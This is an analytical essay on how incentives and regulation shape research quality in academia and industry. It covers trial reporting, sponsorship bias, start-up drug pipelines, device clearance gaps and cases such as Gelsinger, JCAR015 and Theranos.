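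Scientists have reason to hurry. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to a discovery were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. This haste affects companies because chemists need a sufficiently sharp protein structure to design a drug, and about 35% of the structures from competing scientists fell short of the usual threshold. Later teams mostly fixed the problem by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

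The competing group included industry scientists, so the comparison is between rewards, not between universities and companies. It suggests that scientists who join a company but still compete to publish will still rush. This complicates the carried-norms view, since scientists can also bring a habit of rushing with them.

### Leakage in machine-learning papers

Errors pass peer review in machine learning, as they do in biology. Researchers judge a model by training it on some data and testing it on data it has not seen. Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training. The model then performs worse in use than its published score suggests.

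Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected published reports of such errors across the sciences. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed older statistical methods. Every paper that made this claim had leakage or a similar error, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it.

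The list is a minimum, because it includes only errors that somebody has found and reported. It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sound papers to compare it with. Most of the papers used machine learning as a tool in medicine, political science and other fields, so the count is weaker evidence about the computer scientists who build the models. The list does show that a whole literature can share the same mistake for years when nobody loses money by believing it.

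### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The evidence so far is about whether findings are true, but universities also run trials on people, and one of these became gene therapy's best-known failure. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with a strict diet and drugs. In September 1999 he joined a Phase I trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. He did not expect it to cure him. Four days after the infusion he died of a massive immune reaction.

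FDA inspectors then found that the researchers had given Gelsinger the infusion although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit the day before. They also found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. In January 2000 the agency halted all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. The university later paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

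James Wilson, the institute's director, had also founded a company called Genovo, which paid for about a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to sell the institute's discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. The university had reviewed and allowed this arrangement, and Wilson denied that money had influenced him.

Supporters of the erosion view can fairly say that Genovo's money brought a company's motives into a university. But the scientists, the ethics review and the consent form were all the university's, and the trial still went ahead. Ambition alone might also have been enough to compromise the research, as it seems to be for the structural biologists, who race for credit without owning shares.

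Like Pennsylvania, other institutions failed to report serious side effects. The National Institutes of Health also required researchers to report these immediately in gene therapy trials. After Gelsinger's death, it asked researchers using the same kind of virus, in universities and companies, to check their records. They found 691 serious side effects, of which they had reported 39 on time.

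## What drug and device companies add: testing, records and reporting

The trial rules that the Pennsylvania researchers broke apply equally to companies. But a company that develops a university's discovery must also follow detailed rules on animal studies, manufacturing and design, which most university laboratories never deal with. Much of the work these rules require is documentation.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

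A company's animal safety studies must follow good laboratory practice. The FDA introduced these rules in 1979, after its inspectors had found careless and sometimes falsified animal data at drug companies and the laboratories they hired. Each study needs a written plan, a director who is responsible for all of it and an archive for the raw data. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work and reports to management. A university laboratory usually has no such unit, and its raw data may leave with the student who collected them.

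Good laboratory practice covers only safety studies. It does not govern tests of whether a drug works, so it would not have caught the cancer findings that Amgen failed to confirm. A safety study can also meet every requirement and still use an unsuitable animal.

The company also has to make the drug under good manufacturing practice. A chemist who makes two grams for a mouse experiment only has to make them pure enough for that experiment, but a manufacturer has to make the same drug every time. It must record how it made each batch, test the batch for identity, strength and purity, and give a quality unit the power to reject it. The FDA relaxed the detailed rules for most Phase I drugs in 2008, so for those drugs the rules apply in full only from Phase II. Few university laboratories have the rooms or staff for this work, although some university hospitals run manufacturing units for cell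 and gene therapies.

Trials in people follow good clinical practice, an international standard. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and volunteers give informed consent. The sponsor reports serious side effects and sends monitors to check the trial's data against patients' hospital records. Universities differ from companies here mainly in money and experience. A typical Phase III trial costs about $21 million, and more than a third of that goes to staff.

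Hoffmann, Bauer and Grossmann (2024), in *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials*, surveyed 20 academic trial centres in 15 countries, most of which work on both kinds of trial. All 20 followed good clinical practice. Lack of money was a problem in academic trials for 65% of the centres and in company trials for 11%. Lack of knowledge or experience was a problem in academic trials for 35% and in company trials for 11%. But companies had more trouble finding patients. Taken together, the differences were not statistically significant. The centres also provide the expertise they think academic researchers lack.

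One of their own trials shows how a small budget can affect a study. An academic sponsor had costed a grant-funded Phase I trial in infectious disease very precisely. Then a drug arrived late, recruitment was slow, more volunteers dropped out than expected, and the sponsor had to change the plan. The centre cut its own budget to keep the trial going while the sponsor applied for new grants. Volunteers in a trial like this have taken a risk for nothing if it stops early.

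### The design record for a device

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, sets the quality rules for device makers. It adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and replaces a rule from 1996. A maker has to write down what the device must do, show that the finished design does it, and record every change and who approved it. For an infusion pump, one requirement might be an alarm that sounds within ten seconds of a blockage. Engineers test whether the alarm meets that limit, and then whether nurses on a noisy ward hear it and know what to do. The maker keeps these records in a design and development file, which has largely the same contents as the old rule's design history file.

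The FDA began requiring this record after tracing about 44% of the quality problems behind device recalls between 1983 and 1989 to the design of the devices. University engineers often build a prototype first and then write up the version that works, so a spin-out may have to reconstruct the reasons for the design later. The record is especially important because many devices reach the market without a trial in patients.

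The 2026 rule also lets FDA inspectors read a company's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule generally kept from them. This gives the agency a better view of the company's risk culture, but managers may write audits less frankly if they expect inspectors to read them.

### Who reports trial results

European rules require the sponsor of a drug trial to post its results on a public register within 12 months of the trial's end. A 2012 European Commission guideline applied this rule to trials registered since 2004, except most Phase I trials, and gave sponsors until 21 December 2016 to post overdue results. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, checked the register in January 2018 and found 7,274 trials with results due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials,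 and non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, for 11.0%. Sponsors that ran many trials posted results for a much larger share of them than sponsors that ran few, but the gap between commercial and non-commercial sponsors remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of trials each sponsor ran.

Some trials with no results on the register have published them in journals. Goldacre and colleagues searched for 100 of the unreported trials and found 46 in journals. If journals had published 46% of the unreported trials of each kind, readers could have found results somewhere for about 83% of the company trials and 52% of the others, which would halve the gap. But a register entry has to cover side effects and every outcome that the sponsor planned to measure, while a journal article often leaves some out.

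*Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* (Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues, 2019) used a larger tracker, covering 29,377 trials on the American register that ended between 2006 and 2015. The tracker also counted linked journal articles. Companies had disclosed 74% of their trials and other sponsors 46%. Of the 69 companies, 27 had disclosed at least 80% of their trials, compared with only two of the 254 other sponsors. Two of the researchers worked for a drug company and others for a contractor to the industry, but an independent group built the tracker.

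Later and smaller counts mostly show the same gap. RAPS reported the European Medicines Agency's figures in 2019. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* followed trials in Switzerland, and Aldurdunji (2026), in *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*, counted completed trials with at least one Saudi site. Many of the non-industry trials in the Saudi count tested procedures or behaviour, which drug-trial laws often don't cover.

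| Source | Trials | Companies | Other sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | 7,274 due on the EU register, January 2018 | 68.1% | 11.0% |
| Baronikova and colleagues | 29,377 completed 2006–2015, register or linked article | 74% | 46% |
| RAPS | EU register, 2019 | 77.2% | 23.6% |
| *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* | 103 completed by August 2020, register only | 53.8% | 2.6% |
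| Aldurdunji | 933 completed, register only, August 2025 | 48% | 4% |

Legal duty can't explain the European gap by itself, because companies and universities had the same duty and neither faced a penalty at the time. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that many universities did not know about the rule or had nobody in charge of following it. The law makes the sponsor responsible for reporting, but in practice the lead researcher or an administrator has to do it, and that person may since have changed jobs or retired. Large drug companies run enough trials to employ people to handle reporting.

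Universities improved their reporting under pressure. The 2018 study came with a public website that ranked sponsors, and according to DeVito, in *European clinical trial registry fills significant medical evidence gaps*, it led to hearings in Britain and an international campaign. By 2021, the most active non-commercial sponsors in Britain had posted 94% of their due results, while those in Spain, France and the Netherlands had posted between 4% and 21%. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raised the concern that the improvement was narrow, with universities reporting only the minority of their trials that the European rules covered. Drug regulators in six countries also began prompting sponsors to publish results, an effort that campaigners called "remarkably successful" in RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to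 make results public*.

A stronger law has not solved the problem. Since 2022, a new EU regulation has allowed national authorities to punish sponsors that don't report. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, May 2026) covers the first 234 trials due under it. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no real results for the other 98. Some had uploaded documents that didn't give the number of participants. Bruckner campaigns for trial transparency, but the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) does not dispute the problem and lists new reminders and better monitoring as measures to address it. According to Citeline, which sells compliance services to drug companies, no sponsor has yet faced a sanction, and Bruckner's study had too few trials to compare companies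 with universities.

The evidence is mixed on whether industry-funded trials are more likely to be published in journals. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, found in 2024 that trials without industry funding had about twice the odds of publication of those with it. Trials with positive results had nearly three times the odds of those with negative or inconclusive results. But *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site*, a study of trials run after approval, reports that about four-fifths of industry-funded trials were published, compared with two-thirds of the others. The Swiss researchers found no difference, with about half of each group published in journals. Companies' advantage is therefore clearest on the registers, where rules specify exactly what to post and by when.

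### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Cochrane has also found that company-funded trials report favourable results more often than independently funded ones. Its 2012 review pooled 48 papers and found that company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*). The 2017 update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers and found a relative risk of 1.27 for favourable results on whether a treatment works, and 1.34 for favourable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 independently funded trials favoured the treatment, a relative risk of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 company-funded trials did.

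The reviewers found that company trials were similar to other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients the researchers lost track of and whether they dropped planned outcomes from their reports. Company trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who got which treatment. Independent safety monitoring may also be more common in company trials. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* (Sándor-Bajusz, Kraut and colleagues, 2022) found that outside committees monitored 55% of the company trials that Hungary authorised in 2012 and three of the nine academic ones.

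A company's trial can use good methods and still favour its product, because the standard checks assess whether a trial answered its question fairly, not whether the question was a good one. Suppose a new painkiller and an established one each help 50 of every 100 patients, and a placebo helps 30. A flawless trial against the placebo will show that the new drug works, but one against the established drug will show no advantage, so the new drug's maker has little reason to pay for it. If the maker does run that trial but gives the established drug at a dose that helps only 40 of every 100 patients, the new drug will look better even with perfect randomisation and blinding.

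*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Companies don't always choose these comparisons to make a drug look better, since some diseases have no established treatment and regulators often accept a placebo comparison.

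Sponsors have similar freedom in choosing which outcome to measure. A trial can measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks, or stop before a slow side effect appears. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) lists these choices along with doses, definitions and the kind of patients enrolled, and says that Merck used most of them in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Companies have sometimes gone further than design choices. Court documents about the antidepressant citalopram showed that employees of its maker, Forest Laboratories, published conclusions that the trial data did not support.

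Company-funded trials may also succeed more often for reasons other than bias. Companies drop many weak compounds before they reach large trials, and university trials more often compare treatments already in use, where nobody expects a clear winner. Sismondo argues that the difference must be bias because independent funding has no consistent direction, but that does not follow if the two groups are testing different drugs. Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, also overstates the evidence when she calls it "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review rated its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low.

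But better drugs can't explain why conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies (a relative risk of 0.83, from six papers). A good drug would make both look good. A gap between them suggests that the wording was more favourable than the data, which readers can notice only by checking the numbers.

### Who controls the data and the paper

In most company trials, academic doctors recruit the patients and are named as authors, but the company or a contractor handles the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, compared the published papers with the trial plans for 69 company-sponsored trials that appeared in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data independently in one trial and analysed them independently in two, and the company paid them for both analyses.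 The company or its contractor did the analysis alone in 40 trials. The company could influence the publication in 64, usually because its employees were among the authors.

Whoever handles the data decides how to classify what happened to patients. Lundh and colleagues cite antidepressant trials in which staff recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". An academic author who sees only the finished tables cannot notice this. In 40 of the 69 trials, the sponsor could also see results before the trial ended, and in 24 of these it could stop the trial for any reason or for a broad range of reasons. A company that stops a trial when the results look favourable can make a drug look better than it is.

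The papers often described the sponsor's role poorly. In 50 of the 69, readers could not tell from the paper alone who had entered the data. Lundh and colleagues also looked separately at 12 company-funded trials that seemed independent, and found signs of the sponsor's influence in eight. In four, the trial plan gave the sponsor a part in writing the report, but the paper said it had none. These findings come from a single good journal, and the researchers think sponsors may have more control over trials published elsewhere.

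Companies also negotiate rights over publication in advance. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read 647 plans for trials with industry involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and in 393 the company had the right to block a paper or at least review it. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the right to block from the right to review, which a company may want only to protect a patent. An earlier, smaller Danish study did distinguish them, and found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials it covered.

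Most of the published papers did not mention these agreements. Twenty-five papers suggested that the authors were free to publish as they liked, but the plans for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. Among the agreements mentioned in trial plans, 64% left the authors free when a university investigator was the sponsor, compared with 3% when a company was. These trials are more than twenty years old, and journals now ask for more disclosure, but stricter policies can reduce the number of company trials a journal publishes. This happened at the American journal *JAMA* when it began to require independent analysis by academics.

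Moving a drug into a company improves the parts of safety practice that an inspector can check, such as archived data, consistent batches, blinding and monitoring. It also makes results more likely to be posted on a trial register. It does not make a company more willing to test its drug against the strongest rival, let outsiders analyse the data or write a modest conclusion. Companies are more candid with regulators than with doctors because they can't get approval without handing over their data. For example, the FDA received antidepressant trials with both good and bad results, but journals published mostly the good ones, so for years doctors who relied on journals saw stronger evidence for the drugs than the FDA did.

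## Whether start-up drug companies push weak candidates forward

A start-up built on one university discovery may have to close if it drops the drug, so its managers have more reason than those of a large company to keep developing a weak candidate.

### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested whether this affects which drugs go forward. They searched research summaries from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's annual meetings between 1990 and 2002 for Phase I trials of new cancer drugs, and followed the 235 candidates owned by publicly traded companies. Cancer suited the question because its trials have a common measure of success, the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

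A company was classed as "early stage" if its yearly revenue was $30 million or less, which in practice meant it had no drug on the market. Early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their candidates into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for mature companies. In the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, tumours shrank in an average of 6% of patients, against 12% in the mature companies' trials, and a much smaller share of the early-stage companies' drugs went on to Phase III. The pattern was strongest among early-stage companies that held more than $30 million in cash.

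| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The last figure was 13.6% for all early-stage companies. Tumours shrank in only 4% of patients in trials by those with more cash.

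Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the small companies were taking bigger risks for bigger payoffs, which could have justified their high failure rate. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and adjusting for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The few drugs that early-stage companies got to market also sold less, with average first-year sales of $12.7 million, compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs.

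The tumour results are the weakest part of the evidence. The gap could be distinguished from chance only after the researchers adjusted for cancer type, cancer stage and earlier treatment. They also had no results for trials that companies never finished or reported. These missing results do not affect the counts of drugs that reached Phase III.

### A rule for when to stop

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple decision rule. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A the amount that the company could get for the compound if it stopped now. The company's owners do best if it goes ahead only when

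pX − I ≥ A

Managers also gain something from keeping the project alive, which economists call a private benefit. They keep their jobs, and they keep using knowledge that may be worth little anywhere else. If this benefit is b, managers who can decide for themselves will go ahead when

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose a successful drug would be worth $400 million, the trial costs $24 million, and the company could sell the compound today for $10 million. The owners need the drug to be worth at least $34 million on average, so the trial makes sense for them if its chance of success is 8.5% or more. If keeping the project alive is worth $16 million to the managers, they will go ahead at 4.5%. They would therefore test a drug with a 6% chance of success. That drug is worth $24 million on average, which only covers the trial, so the owners lose the $10 million they could have had from a sale.

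Managers who push weak candidates forward are not necessarily cynical. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that b can also stand for excessive optimism, and a scientist who has spent ten years on a compound may sincerely overrate it.

The rule also explains why cash might make matters worse. A company with no money has to raise the whole $24 million from investors, who will refuse unless the drug is worth at least that much on average, which requires a 6% chance. A company that already has the $24 million can go ahead at 4.5% without asking anyone. But a shortage of money can stop good projects too. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) found that companies increasingly cite lack of funding when they end drug projects, and do so more often when raising money by selling shares becomes expensive.

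But private benefits can't explain the whole pattern. Early-stage companies got 8 of their 96 original candidates (8%) to Phase III, against 22 of 139 (16%) for mature companies, and early-stage companies with more cash got one of 41. If both kinds of company had started with equally good drugs, a lower threshold for entering Phase II would have added weak candidates without removing strong ones, so early-stage companies would have got at least as large a share to Phase III. Either early-stage companies' drugs were worse from the start, or they ran Phase II less well, or mature companies were better at getting a drug from Phase II to Phase III.

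A weak candidate in Phase II also doesn't mean that validation was weak. Drugs could fail these trials, and most did. The losses fell mainly on investors and on the trial patients, who took the risks of a drug that seldom shrank a tumour. Later patients were mostly protected, because the company still had to get the drug through Phase III and the FDA.

### Inexperience

A small company may simply be worse at running trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, studied about 1,900 compounds that more than 900 companies developed between 1988 and 2000. They measured a company's experience by the number of drugs it had already worked on in the same phase. In Phase II, a drug had a 69% chance of success if the company had worked on one earlier drug and 81% if it had worked on 25. In Phase III, the chance rose from 51% with one earlier drug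 to 81% with 30. Experience made little difference in Phase I, where trials are small and simple. (These rates are high partly because the researchers counted each disease separately, and companies try promising drugs against more diseases.)

Guedj and Scharfstein had read an earlier draft of Danzon and colleagues' paper and replied that large companies may do better in Phase II because they leave their weak drugs out of it. That is possible, but Danzon and colleagues' own figures make both this explanation and the one based on experience less certain. The advantage of experience faded once they allowed each of the 22 largest companies to have its own success rate, so it may come from particular companies rather than from experience. Small companies working alone were about four percentage points more likely than average to get a drug through Phase I, which fits the idea that they have a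 low threshold for moving drugs forward. But they did no worse than average in Phase II, where a low threshold should have led to more failures.

Small companies with a larger partner did much better in Phase II, by 13 percentage points when the partner was a large company. Partners may contribute skill or just choose better drugs. But in the cancer sample, having a partner made very little difference to whether an early-stage company's drug moved forward.

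Guedj and Scharfstein also left out 65 candidates that belonged to private companies, partly because these companies' accounts were hard to get. Half of the early-stage companies in their sample had been on the stock market for five years or more. The study therefore provides little evidence about the years just after a university discovery becomes a company, when venture investors have the most control. The researchers thought that such investors could help, because they can refuse the next round of money, or do harm, because an investor who wants to list the company soon may want it to have a drug in Phase II, even a poor one.

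### Large companies have the problem too

Later research has found a similar reluctance to stop projects in companies with plenty of other drugs. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied 3,802 drug projects at 42 of the world's largest drug companies between 2006 and 2020. The share of these companies that tied managers' bonuses to research goals, such as the number of drugs that moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020.

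Where companies paid managers this way, drugs from their own laboratories did worse in Phase II than drugs they had licensed from others. The gap widened after a company introduced the bonuses and showed no clear trend before, so the companies were probably not just reacting to a run of failures. The number of in-house projects also grew. Da Rin and colleagues think the gap appears in Phase II because the project team then knows much more about a drug's weaknesses than its superiors do. By Phase III there is more evidence, and the cost of the trials leads everyone to examine it more closely.

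The companies had noticed some of this themselves. GSK's head of research said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Da Rin and colleagues cite a review in which AstraZeneca looked at 28 drugs that had failed in Phase II because they didn't work. Five had entered the phase on weak evidence, and the company suspected that yearly targets had encouraged teams to move them along.

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, found that unexpected trial delays also make companies less likely to drop a drug. They compared companies' expected and actual completion dates in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects. A delay one standard deviation longer cut the chance of stopping by about four percentage points, from an average of 31%.

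A delay might be good news if the company used the time to learn something useful. To rule this out, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays that arose because hospitals had become busy with other trials, and found the same effect. It was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. It was also nearly identical in companies with more than ten projects, so a lack of alternative projects can't be the cause. This doesn't refute Guedj and Scharfstein, because small companies made up less than a quarter of Guenzel and Liu's sample and the question was about delay. But it makes it harder to treat reluctance to stop as peculiar to start-ups.

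Guenzel and Liu also checked whether the extra persistence harmed patients after approval. Drugs that reached the market after such delays had slightly more reports of side effects, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Investors who stop good projects

Venture investors usually own parts of several companies, so they should find it easier than a founder to drop a weak drug, but they may not drop the right ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?*, followed the drug projects of 1,387 American start-ups from 2000 to 2020 and compared venture firms that held many companies with those that concentrated on a few. The firms with fewer companies were more likely to put their own people on a start-up's board.

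Start-ups with concentrated investors moved their projects forward more slowly. They were also more likely to drop a project because something else had priority, but no more likely to drop one because it didn't work or the money had run out. The slowdown appeared mainly before Phase II, when nobody yet has good evidence about whether a drug works. Among start-ups with the most concentrated investors, 2.8% eventually listed on a stock market, against 22.9% of those with the most diversified investors. Diversified investors may attract better start-ups, so Li and colleagues also looked at cases in which outside events pushed a start-up's existing investors to concentrate. Projects slowed down in those cases too.

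Investors and founders may want different things. A venture fund has a limited life, so a slow project is unattractive to it even if the project is promising. A fund that owns two companies working on the same disease may also prefer that they not compete.

The researchers' main example is Acerta Pharma, which in 2014 had a blood-cancer drug called acalabrutinib and could not afford to pursue every use for it. The founding chief executive wanted to target the most common adult leukaemia, where the drug would have to beat an established rival in a long trial. The lead investor preferred a rarer cancer with a quicker route to approval, and the founder lost the job. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, the same investor had also invested in the rival drug. The FDA approved acalabrutinib for the rarer cancer in 2017, and sales at first stayed below $100 million a year. Approval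 for the common leukaemia followed in 2019, and by 2023 annual sales had reached $2.5 billion.

The founder was right about the market, but the investor's plan produced an approved drug within three years, and the larger approval came only two years after that. One case chosen for its outcome can't show how often investors are wrong, but it does show that outsiders may not be able to tell whether an investor stopped a project because it was weak or because it didn't suit the investor. An investor's decision to drop a university discovery that went to a start-up is therefore poor evidence that the discovery was bad.

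### JCAR015

JCAR015 was a treatment for leukaemia that used the patient's own immune cells. Doctors took the cells out, added a gene that made them attack the cancer, grew more of them and put them back. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed it, and Juno Therapeutics, a start-up that several cancer centres had helped create, took it over. In 2016 Juno was testing it in a Phase II trial called ROCKET, in adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment.

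Patients first had chemotherapy to prepare the body for the new cells. They initially received only cyclophosphamide, and Juno later added a second drug, fludarabine. Three patients then died of swelling in the brain. OncLive's *Clinical Hold Placed on Phase II JCAR015 Trial in ALL* reported that the first died in May and that nobody could determine the cause. Two more died within a week of each other, and the FDA halted the trial in July.

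Juno blamed fludarabine and proposed to leave it out. The FDA accepted the new protocol and lifted the halt after about a week, according to CGTLive's *Clinical Hold Again Placed on Phase II Trial of JCAR015 in ALL*. In November two more patients died of brain swelling, and Juno itself stopped the trial. AJMC's *Juno's ROCKET Trial, Evaluating CAR-T Treatment in Leukemia Patients, Shelved* (2017) reported that Juno ended the programme on 1 March 2017, mainly because of the toxicity.

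It was reasonable to suspect fludarabine, since the deaths had followed its introduction. But three deaths, one of them unexplained, could not establish that it was the only cause, and Juno could find out in the trial only by treating more patients. Clinical Trials Arena described Juno as "racing towards approval" at the time, and other companies were close behind or ahead with similar treatments. That gave Juno a reason to prefer an explanation that let it restart quickly. The FDA wasn't competing with anyone and still agreed to the restart, so a regulator's power to block a trial doesn't guarantee a long pause.

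The case fits the private-benefit account badly in other ways. JCAR015 was not a weak candidate in the sense of failing to work. Juno's chief executive, Hans Bishop, said in November that the early results were encouraging and that these patients had few or no other options. For people that ill, a slow decision can also lead to deaths. Juno had other cell therapies in development, so dropping this one would not have closed the company.

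Similar treatments from other research centres did reach patients. In August 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, which Novartis had developed from work at the University of Pennsylvania, for children and young adults with the same leukaemia. Two months later it approved Yescarta, a lymphoma treatment that the start-up Kite had developed with the National Cancer Institute, although a patient in Kite's trial had also died of brain swelling. Autolus, a spin-out from University College London, won approval in 2024 for a treatment for adults with the leukaemia that Juno had targeted.

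These comparisons don't isolate the company's effect. Kymriah's first patients were younger, and Yescarta's had a different cancer. JCAR015 and Yescarta also used one component to activate the immune cells, while Kymriah and the Autolus treatment used another that makes the cells multiply more slowly. Still, Autolus was a young company working on the same disease in adults, so the start-up route alone can't account for the deaths. Juno also took a second therapy, from research centres in Seattle, into trials. The FDA approved it for lymphoma in 2021, after Juno had changed owners twice.

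## How start-ups behave where regulation leaves gaps

Juno and the other drug start-ups needed FDA approval before they could sell anything. A start-up that makes a medical device or runs a blood-testing laboratory can often reach patients with much less evidence, and most software companies need no permission. These companies better show how much testing a start-up does when the law requires little.

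### Two gaps in American device law

The maker of a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, usually has to run trials to show that the device is safe and works. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, spares companies from running a new trial every time they improve a catheter or a thermometer.

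A maker can bring a device to market by showing the FDA that it is equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been compared only with an older device, so a chain of devices can rest on very little evidence from patients. Performance can also decline along the chain. Suppose the original device finds 95 of every 100 tumours, and the FDA treats a successor that finds two fewer as equivalent. If each maker compares its device only with the one before, the fifth successor may find only 85.

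Nearly all medical AI takes this route. The FDA's quality rules still require makers to keep design records, but those records need not include a trial in patients. An August 2026 article gives the result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Weaker evidence is more common. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported some clinical study for half of the devices when the FDA authorised them, although most of these studies used existing patient data and only 2% were randomised trials. Makers stated that they had done no clinical study for a quarter of the devices.

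The other gap concerns laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses itself. A laboratory can run its own test on samples sent in from elsewhere without the FDA permission that a company needs to sell a blood-test kit to hospitals, even if it serves just as many patients. For decades the FDA said it had the authority to regulate these tests but chose not to. Laboratories instead answer to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health-insurance programmes, under a 1988 law known as CLIA. According to *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research*, CMS reviews a laboratory's validation of its own test at a routine inspection every two years, by which time the laboratory is already reporting results to patients.

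| Route | Who reviews the evidence | When | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | FDA | Before sale | A high-risk device is safe and works |
| De Novo | FDA | Before sale | A new kind of device, with no predicate, is safe and works |
| 510(k) | FDA | Before sale | The device is substantially equivalent to its predicate |
| Laboratory-developed test | CMS or an accrediting body | After testing has begun | The test measures accurately in that laboratory |

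Several attempts to close the laboratory gap have failed. The FDA published a plan in 2014 and withdrew it in 2016, and Congress considered a bill several times between 2018 and 2022 without passing it. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated these tests as devices. Two laboratory associations sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, finding that laboratory tests are services, not devices. FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests* records that the agency restored the old wording that September.

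The gap was therefore still open in 2026, and the rules that do cover laboratories may become looser. CMS asked for comments on its CLIA rules by 14 September. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the pathologist Sundling (2026) reported that a professional society expected the agency to propose deregulation next. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the groups that had sued the FDA, told CMS that every laboratory should meet or exceed the CLIA standards, but that laboratories also need freedom to develop new tests.

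Universities also use the regulatory gap for laboratory-developed tests, and university hospitals and non-profit laboratories did more than any start-up to keep it open. They have good reasons to want it. In *LDTs in Flux* (Molinelli, Dietzen and colleagues, 2026), a panel of directors from such laboratories gave examples of tests that no manufacturer finds worth selling, many of them for children or rare diseases. One measures the level of busulfan, a toxic drug, so that doctors can work out the next dose. Dietzen, who works at a children's hospital, conceded that some "bad" actors had used the route to escape scrutiny, but thought this was rare. The panellists' institutions would have had to pay for compliance if the gap had closed, and at one of them half of all tests were laboratory-developed.

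### Theranos

The best-known company to use the gap was Theranos, which promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was a Stanford undergraduate who had assisted in the laboratory of Channing Robertson, a chemical engineering professor. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) describes her patent application for an arm patch that would diagnose and treat illness. A Stanford professor of medicine told her the patch was not feasible, but Robertson encouraged her, and she left in 2004 to run the company. Theranos gained contacts and prestige from Stanford, but it was not a spin-out in the usual sense. It had no published university finding that an investor could have asked another laboratory to repeat.

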